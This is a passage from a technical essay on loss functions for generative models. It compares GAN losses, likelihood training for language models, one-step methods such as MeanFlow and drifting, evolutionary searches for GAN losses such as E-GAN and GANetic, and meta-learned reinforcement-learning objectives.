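The theorem requires only one penalty, but training with one penalty was unstable at every strength from 0.1 to 100. Early in training, the generated images are nothing like the real ones, so a penalty at the real images does little to restrain the discriminator elsewhere, and its gradients there exploded. Once both penalties had made training stable, the loss formula made a large difference. The Dirac-GAN can't show this effect because it has only one real item, so there are no others to leave out.

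R3GAN also did well on photographs. On 256-pixel faces it reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the GAN it started from. On CIFAR-10 it scored 1.96. It is less clear how much the loss contributed to these results. Huang and colleagues first stripped StyleGAN2 of its many tricks, which raised its FID in a short training run from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern network architecture then lowered it to 7.05. They argue that the architecture was usable only because the loss was stable. That is plausible, but this sequence of experiments didn't test the new architecture with the old loss.

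Shared software also narrows the choice of loss. *StudioGAN* (2022), a library for building and comparing GANs, provides seven architectures and 12 regularisation modules but only four adversarial losses. A researcher who uses it can try a different built-in regulariser in minutes, but must write code and retune the rest of the training setup to use a fifth loss.

### Why language models train on likelihood

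Likelihood dominates the pretraining of language models partly for mathematical reasons. A language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, typically between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, so it can compute the exact probability of each one. Every token of the training text therefore provides an exact gradient. This gradient pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to its own probability. A GAN would have to pass gradients through the choice of a token, but a token can't change by a small amount.

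There is also no second network, so training lowers one fixed function. The eigenvalues at a minimum are then always real, because they come from a symmetric matrix of second derivatives, so training can't circle as it does in the Dirac-GAN. Training can still go wrong, for example when the learning rate is too high, but that is usually easier to fix.

Likelihood also produces numbers that people can compare. If two models use the same tokens and test text, the one with the lower average loss has the smaller KL divergence from the data. GANs have no such number, which is why Lucic and colleagues needed FID. The energy loss has a similar weakness. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* uses it to train on vectors that stand for chunks of text. The value of the loss depends on how a separate network lays out those vectors, so it could not be used to compare models. The paper therefore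 introduced a new score, BrierLM, based on the squared loss for probabilities.

Developers also rely on the likelihood loss falling smoothly as models and datasets grow, which lets them forecast a large model's loss from small ones. Other measures may be predictable too. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* reports a nearly linear relationship between BrierLM and the likelihood loss in ordinary language models, with a correlation of −0.97 (negative because a higher BrierLM is better). If the likelihood loss is predictable, BrierLM probably is too. People know how the likelihood loss scales because they have spent years measuring it.

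It is hard to tell whether researchers use likelihood because it works better or because they are used to it. They chose today's architectures, optimisers and learning rates because they worked with likelihood, so any other loss starts at a disadvantage. A fair test would resemble the one by Lucic and colleagues. It would train the same architecture on the same tokens with several strictly proper losses, tune each equally hard, and repeat the comparison at several model sizes. It would also need to compare the models' performance on tasks, since comparing them by likelihood would favour those trained on it. Habit would be the better explanation if likelihood's advantage disappeared as the tuning budget rose, but an advantage that persisted or grew with model size would justify its use.

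### Learning without a falling divergence

The case for a small set of losses rests partly on the idea that a good GAN loss should reduce some divergence at every step. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on the two-parallel-lines example that had motivated the Wasserstein GAN. By this reasoning, a GAN with the original type of loss shouldn't be able to learn there, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence provides no gradient.

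Fedus and colleagues ran the experiment with the non-saturating loss, and the generated line moved onto the real one. The size of the gradient partly explains this. If the discriminator gives a generated item a 1% chance of being real, the slope of −log D with respect to the discriminator's raw score is 99 times that of log(1 − D), so a small difference in the discriminator's scores is enough to move the generator. But the fit got worse when the lines lay in a space of more dimensions, and also when the discriminator took 100 steps for each generator step, which brings training closer to true divergence minimisation.

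They also added the WGAN-GP penalty, which people had justified by properties of the Wasserstein distance, to the non-saturating loss. It helped there too, as did the DRAGAN penalty, and neither was clearly better. In related work, Kodali and colleagues had blamed mode collapse on bad local equilibria, where the discriminator is very steep around some real items, and found that their penalty helped with several losses.

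The theory that led people to a loss or penalty may not explain why it works. A designer who considers only formulas derived from a divergence will miss some that train well. Gonzalez and colleagues give this as a reason to search for GAN losses automatically.

### New objectives from 2025 and 2026

People have also kept finding new objectives by hand. Three recent ones are meant to speed up generation, and models trained with them produce a sample in one step, where diffusion models take dozens or hundreds.

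The energy loss in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* lets a model produce four tokens at a time. A separate network compresses the four tokens into one vector, from which it can recover them with over 99.9% accuracy, and the language model predicts the next vector. No list of possible vectors exists, so the model can't compute probabilities. It draws eight samples at each position instead, and the loss compares them with 100 slightly varied versions of the true vector. A model with 371 million weights came close to an ordinary one with 281 million (BrierLM 5.7 against 6.1) and needed 44% less computation to train. With only one token per vector, however, the method needed more computation than an ordinary model and still scored lower. This is some evidence that likelihood is better for predicting single tokens, although the experiment changed the representation as well as the loss.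 The compression network also trains on likelihood.

*Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) has a flow-matching model predict an average velocity instead of the velocity at one moment. In the earlier example with data at +1 and −1, a noise sample at 0.3 starts with velocity 0.3, so a single full-length step at that velocity would take it to 0.6, where there are no data. The path curves and ends at +1. Its average velocity is 0.7, and a model that predicted this number could reach +1 in one step.

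Nobody knows the average velocities in advance, but calculus relates them to the momentary ones. *MeanAudio* (2025), which applies the method to sound, shows that the two differ by the length of the time interval multiplied by the rate at which the average changes along the path. Training computes this correction from the network's current output, applies it to the momentary velocity, and uses the result as the target for a squared error. When the interval is zero, the correction is also zero and the loss becomes ordinary flow matching.

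The third objective departs furthest from earlier practice. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, train a generator with neither a discriminator nor a path from noise to data. One training step goes as follows:

1. The generator turns a batch of random numbers into samples.
2. For each sample, the program averages the positions of the real items in the batch. An item at distance d gets the weight e^(−d/τ), so near items count most, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
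3. It averages the positions of the generated samples in the same way.
4. It subtracts the second average from the first. The result is the drift, which points towards real items and away from other generated ones.
5. It adds the drift to the sample and freezes the result as a target. Gradient descent then reduces the squared distance between the sample and its target, treating the target as a constant.

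Suppose the real items are at −1 and +1, the samples are at 0 and 1, and τ is 1. For the sample at 0, the two real items have equal weights and average 0. The generated samples have weights of 1 (for itself) and 0.37, and average 0.27. The drift is −0.27, so the sample moves towards the real item at −1, which has no sample yet. For the sample at 1, the averages are 0.76 and 0.73, so the drift is only 0.03 and the sample hardly moves. Once the samples reach −1 and +1, the two averages are equal everywhere and the drift is zero.

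Zero drift at the samples doesn't prove that they match the data. If both samples were exactly at 0, both averages would be 0 and neither sample would move, but the slightest difference between them would drive them apart. Deng and colleagues leave open whether zero drift everywhere guarantees a match in general. The balance between attraction and repulsion is essential. Making the attraction 1.5 times as strong raised the FID from 8.5 to 41, and removing the repulsion raised it to 177. Freely searching over those two weights would mostly produce failures.

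On 256-pixel ImageNet images, the best drifting model reached an FID of 1.54 in one step. In the same comparison, MeanFlow scored 3.43, an improved version scored 1.72, and the best many-step diffusion model scored 1.13. Much of drifting's success comes from measuring distances between features that a pretrained network extracts from the images, and without those features the method failed on ImageNet. An older loss that also compares samples by distance scored 215 in the same set-up. Computing it in the feature space reduced that to 19, before several further refinements. The features may also make drifting's FID misleadingly low. Huang and colleagues warn that GANs which use a network pretrained on ImageNet get better FIDs without producing images that look better to people, because FID depends on such a network too. In robot control, drifting worked without pretrained features and roughly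 matched a 100-step diffusion model.

Within months, other researchers had related drifting to older methods. *Finite-Particle Convergence Rates for Conservative and Non-Conservative Drifting Models* (2026) reports that, with bell-shaped weights, the drift is the difference between the slopes of two smoothed log-probabilities, which links it to score matching. *Drifting Fields are not Conservative* (2026) shows that with other weights, including those Deng and colleagues used, following the drift is not equivalent to lowering any single loss. The drift then has a rotating part, as the Dirac-GAN's updates do, but a different normalisation removes it.

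Drifting and MeanFlow both depend on the frozen target, which makes training ignore part of the gradient. A search that only combined the networks' outputs into formulas and differentiated them in the ordinary way could not have produced either method.

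## Evolving losses for adversarial networks

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, discards those with the worst fitness and makes new ones by altering or combining the rest. Researchers have used such algorithms to find GAN losses in search spaces ranging from a set of three known losses to any formula built from nine mathematical operators.

### Switching between three known losses

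Wang, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced E-GAN, which changes the generator's loss during training. The discriminator keeps the original loss throughout. At each step, the program makes three copies of the generator and updates each copy once with a different loss. If D is the discriminator's output for a generated item, the three losses are the averages of

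- ½ log(1 − D), the original minimax loss
- −½ log D, the non-saturating loss, which Wang and colleagues call "heuristic"
- (D − 1)², the least-squares loss

The program then scores the three copies, keeps the best one and deletes the others. The discriminator trains for a few steps against the survivor, and the cycle starts again. The fitness function is

F = Fq + γFd

The quality term Fq is the average of D over generated items, so it rewards a generator that fools the discriminator. The diversity term Fd is the negative logarithm of the size of the discriminator's gradient. Wang and colleagues reason that when a generator collapses onto a few kinds of picture, the discriminator easily learns to reject them, so its gradient is large. A small gradient should therefore indicate varied samples. The constant γ balances the two terms.

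The three losses differ only when one network outperforms the other. If D is 0.5, they have the same slope, 0.25, with respect to the discriminator's raw score (its output before conversion to a probability). If D is 0.01, the heuristic loss has 99 times the slope of minimax, and least squares has about four times. The program's choices roughly fit these numbers. Early in training, when the discriminator easily spots generated images, it mostly picked the heuristic and least-squares losses. After about 20,000 steps, it picked minimax more often and the heuristic loss less.

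Wang, Xu and colleagues (2019) published a longer version under the same title, with more measurements. On CIFAR-10, E-GAN reached an FID of 36.2, or 33.2 with a gradient penalty. Keeping eight survivors at each step instead of one lowered the FID to 27.3, and training the generator took about eight times as much computation. They compared these scores with 37.7 for an ordinary GAN with a gradient penalty and 40.2 for WGAN-GP, but took those two from an earlier paper.

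E-GAN's most striking result came from a test with mismatched networks, in which a much weaker discriminator replaced the usual one. On bedroom photographs, three of the four standard GANs scored between 386 and 423 (lower is better), which means their pictures were useless. The fourth scored 129, and E-GAN scored 65. Using the fitness function itself as the generator's loss, without evolution, did worse than E-GAN.

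A later replication was less favourable to E-GAN. In *IE-GAN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) ran E-GAN with its creators' code and compared it with each of the three losses alone, using the same network and gradient penalty.

| Generator loss | FID on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Minimax only | 28.36 |
| Heuristic only | 26.53 |
| Least squares only | 26.77 |
| E-GAN, 1 survivor | 29.38 |
| E-GAN, 8 survivors | 28.45 |

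Switching between the losses was worse than using any one of them throughout. Compared with the scores Wang and colleagues published, these E-GAN scores are better with one survivor and worse with eight. Li and colleagues suggest that a difference in experimental environment may explain the discrepancy. Their comparison of switching with fixed losses is still fairer than the original one, because all the scores come from the same set-up.

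Li and colleagues blame the diversity term. The discriminator's gradient is small when the samples are varied, but also when they are so bad that the discriminator confidently rejects them. As a rough illustration, suppose the gradient has size 0.5 when the discriminator gives everything 0.5, and size 0.01 when it gives generated items 0.01 and real ones 0.99. The diversity scores are then 0.69 for the good generator and 4.6 for the bad one. With γ at 0.5, the value Wang and colleagues used for toy data, the bad generator scores 2.31 overall and the good one 0.85. They used 0.001 for images, which makes such a reversal unlikely. But the three copies are only one update apart, so their quality scores may be nearly equal, and a misleading diversity term could still determine which copy scores highest.

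Li and colleagues replaced the diversity term with the average pixel difference between generated pictures. They also added a fourth copy of the generator, trained to imitate the better outputs of two others. This version reached 24.82, better than all three fixed losses, although the new copy may have contributed as much as the new fitness function.

E-GAN is at level 1 on the scale of invention because it chooses among already published losses. The order of the choices isn't set in advance, but each choice depends on a single update, so the program never tests whether a loss that looks poor now would lead to better results later.

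### TaylorGAN's polynomial coefficients

Gonzalez and colleagues widened the search space with TaylorGAN, which evolves three functions at once: the discriminator's loss on real items, its loss on generated items, and the generator's loss. Each is a cubic polynomial in the discriminator's output D,

a(D − c) + b(D − c)² + d(D − c)³

with four numbers to find, which makes 12 in all. The program could set each number anywhere from −10 to 10. This space contains the Wasserstein and least-squares losses exactly, but it can only approximate the logarithms of the original GAN.

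The task was to turn a labelled plan of a building's front, with its doors and windows marked, into a realistic photograph. The dataset had only 606 images, with a tenth used as the test set. The program used each candidate loss to train a GAN for 60 passes through the training data. It ranked the results by a weighted sum of two measures that compare a generated image with the real photograph. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of light and dark, and higher is better. Perceptual distance compares the features that a pretrained network extracts, and lower is better.

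After 49 generations, the best candidate beat the average of ten runs with the Wasserstein loss:

| | SSIM | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, average of ten runs | 9.44 | 2,130 |
| TaylorGAN | 11.66 | 2,040 |

With the evolved loss, SSIM rose by 24% and perceptual distance fell by 4%. Gonzalez and colleagues also found its colours more realistic than those of the baseline pictures, which all had an orange tint. But they give no spread for the ten baseline runs and only one set of scores for the evolved loss, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is due to chance.

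The comparison also tests more than the loss formula. The GAN trains on two further losses, one for perceptual distance and one that compares features inside the discriminator. The program evolved the weights of both losses and the learning rate, cutting the feature loss's weight from 10 to 4.1 and leaving the perceptual weight close to 10. These settings were tuned over 49 generations, while the baseline kept its standard ones. Training a GAN with the Wasserstein loss and the evolved settings would have separated the effect of the formula from that of the tuning.

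### What TaylorGAN's formulas do

The evolved generator loss has zeros for its linear and cubic terms, which leaves

5.28 (D − 5.22)²

This is a least-squares loss that trains the generator to produce images that the discriminator scores at 5.22, rather than the usual 1. The search over cubic polynomials thus found a generator loss that people had introduced in 2017, but with a different target.

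The discriminator's two losses are stranger. For real items, with u standing for D − 8.34, the loss is

5.65u + 9.49u² + 8.27u³

The slope of the loss for real items is 5.65 + 18.99u + 24.81u², which is positive everywhere, with a minimum of 2.0 at u = −0.38. The slope for generated items never drops below 6.5. Both losses therefore always rise with the score, and unless something bounds the scores, the discriminator can reduce both losses without limit by giving every item, real or generated, an ever lower score. Limiting the discriminator's steepness, as Wasserstein GANs require, would not bound the scores, because subtracting a constant from every score leaves the steepness unchanged. If the scores did have a lower bound, the discriminator would minimize both losses by giving every item that lowest score, which would leave the generator with no signal to learn from.

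Some signal may survive in the meantime. At a score of 0, the slope is about 1,570 for real items and 1,750 for generated ones, so training pushes the generated items' scores down about 11% harder, which is a weak basis for telling them apart. One of the formulas printed by Gonzalez and colleagues may be missing a minus sign. Alternatively, the adversarial game may hardly have mattered, because the perceptual loss trains the generator directly towards the real photograph. Perceptual distance was also one of the two measures used to rank the candidates, so a candidate could have scored well by weakening the discriminator and leaving the generator to learn from the perceptual loss. An experiment without any adversarial loss would show whether this happened.

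TaylorGAN reaches level 2 because its discriminator losses are new cubic formulas, though its generator loss is only at level 1. The discriminator losses as printed fail the validity test from the earlier sections, so there is little evidence that the new formulas are usable objectives.

### Formulas as trees

A polynomial search can only adjust coefficients, whereas genetic programming can change the structure of a formula. It stores each formula as a tree. In the tree for log(y) − x/y, the minus sign is at the top. One branch holds the logarithm with y beneath it, and the other holds a division sign with x and y beneath it. A mutation replaces part of a tree with something random, so the logarithm might become a square root. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree with a branch of another.

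*Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization* (Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, 2019) used this method to find losses for image classifiers. Its program, GLO, built formulas from four arithmetic operations, logarithms, squares and square roots. It started from 80 random formulas and scored each by the accuracy of a digit classifier trained with it for 2,000 steps, a tenth of the full run. Formulas that ignored either the label or the prediction scored zero, as did those that made training break down.

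The best-known result is the Baikal loss mentioned earlier, which they named after the lake because a plot of the loss resembles the shape of the lake's bed. It is the average over all classes of

x/y − log y

where x is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and y is the predicted probability. With two classes and a certain answer, this is lowest when the correct class gets a probability of 1/√2, or 0.71. With ten digits, the best value is only 0.32. The other nine digits then share the rest at 0.08 each, so the classifier still picks the right one.

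Classifiers trained with Baikal averaged 99.33% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 98.99% for cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic loss. A second search that adjusted Baikal's coefficients raised this to 99.47%. The advantage was larger with less training data, and Baikal also beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a dataset not used to evolve it. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen attribute Baikal's advantage to reduced overfitting. Baikal is a clear case of level 2, though in a classifier rather than a generative model.

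### The GANetic search

Akhmedova and Körber (2024), in *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications*, used genetic programming to evolve loss functions for GANs. The formulas could combine the label, the discriminator's output and any constant between −5 and 5, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root, logarithm, exponential, sine and cosine. To prevent errors, the program took absolute values inside roots and logarithms and added 0.00000001 where a formula might divide by zero. The generator and discriminator used the same formula.

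Each search evolved a population of ten formulas for 50 generations. To score one formula, the program trained a small GAN on handwritten digits five times, for 70 passes through the data each time. The fitness combined the average FID of the five runs with their standard deviation, so it favoured losses that worked reliably. Akhmedova and Körber ran eight searches with different settings for mutation and selection. Each search took about 100 hours on a server with eight A100 graphics processors, so all eight used about 6,400 processor-hours.

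To save time, the program calculated each FID from only 256 generated images and 256 real ones, whereas Wang and colleagues used 50,000 generated images. FID depends on the correlations between features, usually 2,048 of them, and 256 images are far too few to estimate so many correlations well. The five repeats reduce the noise from training but don't remove the error from small samples.

The eight winning formulas suggest that the scores were indeed unreliable. One of them is

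e^2.2061 + sin(1.7577) + (x − 4.092)³ − log|x − y|

where x is the label (1 for real, 0 for generated) and y is the discriminator's output. The first three terms don't depend on y, so they have no effect on training. The last term is −log(1 − y) for real items and −log y for generated ones, which is cross-entropy with the two labels exchanged. Since the generator uses the same formula, the exchange makes no difference: the discriminator learns to answer 0 for real items, and the generator learns to get a 0. After some 100 hours, this search had rediscovered the standard loss.

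The evolved formula has the same gradients as ordinary cross-entropy, so the two should perform alike. Yet the standard deviation of its FID over five runs was 2.29, compared with 7.77 for cross-entropy. The gap must come from chance, from having selected the formula because of a lucky set of runs, or from some detail of the implementation. An equally large gap between cross-entropy and a truly new formula would therefore prove little by itself.

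Good scores on digits did not always carry over either. Akhmedova and Körber judged two formulas best, and one of them then failed to train a GAN on CIFAR-10 at all. They named the other one GANetic:

y³ + √(3.985 x/y)

### GANetic's results

The strongest evidence for GANetic comes from CIFAR-10, which was not used in the search. Akhmedova and Körber trained a somewhat larger GAN 25 times with each of six losses. The table gives the FIDs.

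| Loss | Best run | Worst run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial | 9.45 | 72.58 | 18.52 | 16.12 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.06 | 45.30 | 8.34 | 8.92 |
| Hinge | 7.11 | 62.47 | 12.41 | 10.59 |
| Wasserstein | 3.04 | 31.74 | 12.93 | 4.85 |
| Least squares | 4.60 | 80.87 | 17.52 | 15.81 |
| GANetic | 1.52 | 2.76 | 2.20 | 0.39 |

The best cross-entropy run was slightly better than the average GANetic run. GANetic mainly helps by avoiding bad runs, since its worst score was 2.76, compared with 45.30 for cross-entropy. These results come from 25 runs of each loss, so they are much stronger evidence than the five runs on digits.

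These numbers can't be on the usual FID scale. Wang and colleagues list an FID of 7.8 for real CIFAR-10 images, and R3GAN, a far more advanced model, reached 1.96. A small GAN could not plausibly come close to that, so the scores are useful only for comparing the rows of this table. Akhmedova and Körber also report no separate tuning for the five older losses, and none of the rows has a gradient penalty, the best-understood remedy for unstable training.

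Another experiment used GANetic for one network and cross-entropy for the other. The mean FID was 2.51 when only the discriminator used GANetic, nearly as good as when both networks did. It was 9.67 when only the generator used it, worse than with plain cross-entropy.

This may explain some of the results on larger models. Akhmedova and Körber tried GANetic in two of these, the projected GAN and StyleGAN2-ADA, on three medical datasets and three sets of animal faces. GANetic replaced the losses of both the generator and the discriminator in the projected GAN, which uses features from a pretrained network, but only the generator's loss in StyleGAN2-ADA.

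| Dataset | Projected GAN, original loss | Projected GAN, GANetic | StyleGAN2-ADA, original loss | StyleGAN2-ADA, GANetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | 15.50 | 14.57 | 15.77 | 16.2 |
| Digestive tract | 4.01 | 3.81 | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Eye scans | 3.73 | 3.53 | 6.38 | 6.09 |
| Cats | 3.25 | 2.64 | 3.55 | 3.22 |
| Dogs | 7.08 | 6.69 | 7.40 | 9.12 |
| Wild animals | 4.21 | 4.86 | 3.05 | 2.38 |

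GANetic lowered the FID of the projected GAN on five of six datasets, mostly by a little. With StyleGAN2-ADA, it lowered FID on three datasets and raised it on three, and the largest change was an increase. These are single scores without a measure of spread, so small differences may be noise. The large gain on the small GAN didn't carry over to models that already trained well.

Another test used GANs to detect disease. The GAN learns only from healthy images, and an image it can't reproduce well counts as abnormal. GANetic raised the probability that an image with a polyp would be rated more abnormal than a healthy one from 0.907 to 0.987. For glaucoma, the probability barely changed, from 0.778 to 0.782. The abstract of the journal version, *Ganetic loss for generative adversarial networks with a focus on medical applications* (2025), describes the CIFAR-10 results as "better" than those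 of common losses, whereas the preprint described them as "exceptionally better".

### Whether GANetic is a valid and new loss

Akhmedova and Körber found GANetic by experiment rather than deriving it from a divergence. The derivation below, which is not theirs, determines whether the formula meets the validity condition for an adversarial loss.

It depends on two details that their appendix and discussion confirm. The discriminator's last step is always a sigmoid function, so its output y lies between 0 and 1. Real items have the label 1 and generated items the label 0. Leaving out the tiny constants that prevent division by zero, the discriminator's loss is then

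y³ + √(3.985/y) for a real item

y³ for a generated item

Suppose that a share p of the items that look a certain way are real and the rest are generated. The discriminator must give them all the same output, so its average loss on them is

y³ + p√(3.985/y)

Setting the slope to zero gives

3y² = 0.998 p y^(−3/2)

so y^(7/2) = 0.3327p, and the best output is

y = (0.3327p)^(2/7)

The discriminator's best output is 0.73 when every such item is real and 0.60 when half of them are. Akhmedova and Körber put the first value near 0.75, reading the minimum for real items from the curve. Because each share of real items has its own best output, the true share can still be recovered from an ideal discriminator's output, although the scale is distorted.

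At the best output, the second term of the average loss is exactly six times the first. The lowest possible loss is therefore 7y³, or

2.725 p^(6/7)

Real and generated items are equally common in training, so p averages ½ over all items. Because the exponent is less than 1, this curve bends downwards, so its average height is greatest when p is the same for every item. The discriminator's lowest loss therefore peaks at 2.725 × (½)^(6/7), or 1.505, when the real and generated distributions are equal, and is smaller whenever they differ.

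The shortfall from 1.505 is an f-divergence, from the family that Nowozin and colleagues described. Its function is

f(u) = 1.505 − 1.363 u^(6/7) (1 + u)^(1/7)

where u is an item's probability in the real data divided by its probability under the generator. In the earlier example, where cats make up 80% of the real data and half of the generated items, the best discriminator gives cats 0.64 and dogs 0.51, its average loss is 1.494, and the divergence is 0.010. If the generator corrects its proportions, both outputs become 0.60 and the divergence is zero.

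The generator's loss applies the formula for real items, y³ + √(3.985/y), to generated samples, where y is the discriminator's output. The loss falls as y rises to 0.73, and an ideal discriminator never exceeds that value, so raising y always lowers the generator's loss. When the generated and real distributions match, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.60 everywhere, and changing the samples no longer lowers the loss. A perfect match is therefore an equilibrium, as it is for the original GAN.

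GANetic is thus a valid level 2 loss, and the best example from these searches. A person would be unlikely to write down its formula, a cube plus an inverse square root, and its f-divergence is not one of the usual ones. But any suitably curved f gives a valid adversarial loss, so the search found an unfamiliar member of a family that people had already described in full. The discriminator is still the kind of training signal that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, so none of these losses reaches level 3. People also chose the outer score in all of these searches, which rules out level 4.

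### The cap at 0.73 and the question of stability

A discriminator trained with cross-entropy ideally outputs 1 for an item that is certainly real, which requires its raw score to grow without limit. With GANetic, the output stops at 0.73, where the raw score is about 1. This resembles one-sided label smoothing, an older GAN technique that Wang and colleagues mention. It lowers the label for real items, for example from 1 to 0.9, so that the discriminator doesn't become overconfident.

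| Share of real items | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with real labels of 0.73 | GANetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The two methods agree at both ends but not in between, where GANetic's outputs are higher and closer together. Label smoothing was not built into the search, but it produced something similar, as GLO had with Baikal. Another of the eight formulas also has a cap. It reverses the labels, and its best output for a certainly real item is 0.37 instead of 0. This formula had the smallest spread of all on the digits. Akhmedova and Körber think this protection against overconfidence explains GANetic's good results, but they leave a systematic study to future work.

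Neither the divergence nor the behaviour near equilibrium explains the stability. When real and generated items don't overlap at all, the divergence stays at 0.14 however far apart they are, just as the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at 0.69. In the Dirac-GAN, once the discriminator has an adjustable constant that lets it settle at 0.60, GANetic has eigenvalues of about ±0.26i, compared with ±0.5i for the original loss. The real part is still zero, so the networks still circle, only at about half the speed, and a lower learning rate would have the same effect.

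A better candidate explanation is how the discriminator trains when it is far ahead of the generator. When it outputs 0.1 for a generated item, cross-entropy still pushes the raw score down with a slope of 0.1, while GANetic's slope is 0.0027, about 37 times smaller. When it wrongly outputs 0.1 for a real item, GANetic pushes the raw score up about three times as hard as cross-entropy does. The discriminator therefore soon stops learning from generated items it already rejects and learns mainly to recognise real ones, which may keep it from getting too far ahead. This fits the finding that nearly all the benefit came from the discriminator's loss.

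This explanation remains a guess, because no experiment has separated the possible causes. Training the same small GAN 25 times with cross-entropy and real labels of 0.73 would show how much the cap contributes. Another 25 runs with cross-entropy and a gradient penalty would show whether GANetic offers anything beyond that standard remedy.

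## Learning the objective as a neural network

A loss can be a neural network instead of a formula. Small changes to the network's weights then change the loss slightly, so a program can improve the loss step by step, much as it trains a model. Researchers have mostly tried this in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment such as a video game. The agent's policy gives each possible action a probability, and training is meant to raise the agent's return, the total reward it collects.

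### Two nested loops

The inner loop trains an agent on the learned loss by gradient descent, and the outer loop changes the loss network so that agents trained with it collect more reward. Let θ stand for the agent's weights, η for the weights of the loss network and h for the learning rate. By the chain rule, the outer gradient, or meta-gradient, is

d(return)/dη = d(return)/d(final θ) × d(final θ)/dη

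The last factor measures how much the agent's final weights would differ if the loss had been slightly different. Call it s. It starts at 0, and each inner step changes it to

new s = (1 − h × C) s − h × M

where C is the second derivative of the loss with respect to θ, and M is the mixed second derivative with respect to θ and η.

Suppose the agent has one weight, θ, which starts at 0 and earns the highest return at 3. The learned loss is ½(θ − η)², which pulls θ towards η, so C is 1 and M is −1. With h = 0.1, s is 0.1 after one step, 0.19 after two and almost 1 after 100. An outer loop that accounts for all 100 steps will settle on η = 3.

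### Why long training runs are costly

A program normally computes the outer gradient by working backwards through the inner steps. It has to store the intermediate values from every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) reordered the calculation of the second derivatives and cut memory use more than tenfold in some set-ups, but memory use still grows with the number of steps.

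Most programs save memory by optimizing over only a few steps ahead, which biases the result. In the example, an outer loop that optimized only the first step would set η = 30, because one step then takes θ from 0 to exactly 3, but after 100 steps the agent would be at 30. Real systems slide the short window along the whole training run. With a one-step window, that would give η = 3.3, which is much better but still favours early progress over the final result.

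Evolution strategies avoid the problem. The program adds random noise ε, scaled by a constant σ, to the loss network's weights, trains a complete agent with each altered loss and estimates the outer gradient as

average of (final return × ε) / σ

Noise that led to a high return is weighted more heavily, so η moves in that direction. The program doesn't store the agents' training steps, but it must train many agents from start to finish for each small change to the loss.

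Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether this matters. They told a learned update rule how much of the training time had passed. With meta-gradients, the rule failed to make use of this information. With evolution strategies, it developed a schedule that changed during training, and it worked better over a range of training lengths. Such comparisons have been rare, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

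### From a loss network to a two-line formula

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft et al., 2018) used evolution strategies to train a loss network for simulated robots. The network computed a loss from the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps. In each of 5,000 rounds, 256 agents trained on 64 variants of the network. Agents learn nothing from a random loss network, so for the first 500 rounds the researchers mixed in a standard hand-made loss and faded it out.

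In most of the tasks, the loss network didn't receive the rewards, which only the outer loop used. Agents trained with it still learned faster than agents trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), a widely used hand-made method, on the kinds of task for which the loss had evolved. But when a loss had evolved over runs of 128 updates, agents trained for longer got worse and eventually failed. Houthooft and colleagues prevented this by starting some agents from already trained policies during the search.

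Two years later, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) left more to the search, including what the agent predicts. Reinforcement learning agents usually predict the value of a situation, meaning the reward still to come, and use the prediction to judge their actions. In the paper's method, the Learned Policy Gradient, the agent instead output 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network processed a stretch of play in reverse and produced a target for those numbers, along with a signal for raising or lowering the probability of the action taken.

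After the search, the numbers had acquired a meaning, since a small extra network could recover the true values from them for several time horizons at once. A version of the method that used ordinary value predictions performed much worse. Oh and colleagues ran the search on only 15 toy environments, mostly small grids, yet the learned rule trained agents that beat human scores on 14 Atari games. It still performed worse on Atari than the better hand-made methods.

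Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, narrowed the search instead. PPO tracks the ratio, r, of an action's new probability to its old one. Once r passes a set limit in the direction that training favours, PPO stops pushing it further. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this rule is one of a family of penalties on changing the policy, all of which lead to an optimal policy in principle. A penalty belongs to the family if it is never negative, and if both it and its slope are zero when r = 1. Lu and colleagues built these conditions into a small network, so every candidate was valid, and started the search close to PPO.

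The search used one simulated robot, a four-legged "ant", and ran on four graphics processors for two days. The learned penalty beat PPO in most other environments too. A search that started from scratch rediscovered part of PPO's limit but did much worse, despite using 350 specialised chips for two days.

Lu and colleagues then plotted the learned function and wrote a formula that imitated its two main features. Let A be the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average. The penalty is

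(r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A/2) if A is positive

A ln r − 0.6 tanh(A ln r/0.6) if A is negative

with any negative result replaced by zero. For A = 1, the push towards the action falls gradually, to 79% of full strength when its probability has doubled and 42% when it has tripled. For A = −1, training lowers the action's probability to about 56% of its old value, and if it falls further, pushes it back up. Agents therefore keep trying actions that look poor at the moment. The formula performed as well as the network, and anyone with a PPO program can add it in two lines. It is a level 2 result, though people wrote the final version.

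### DiscoRL

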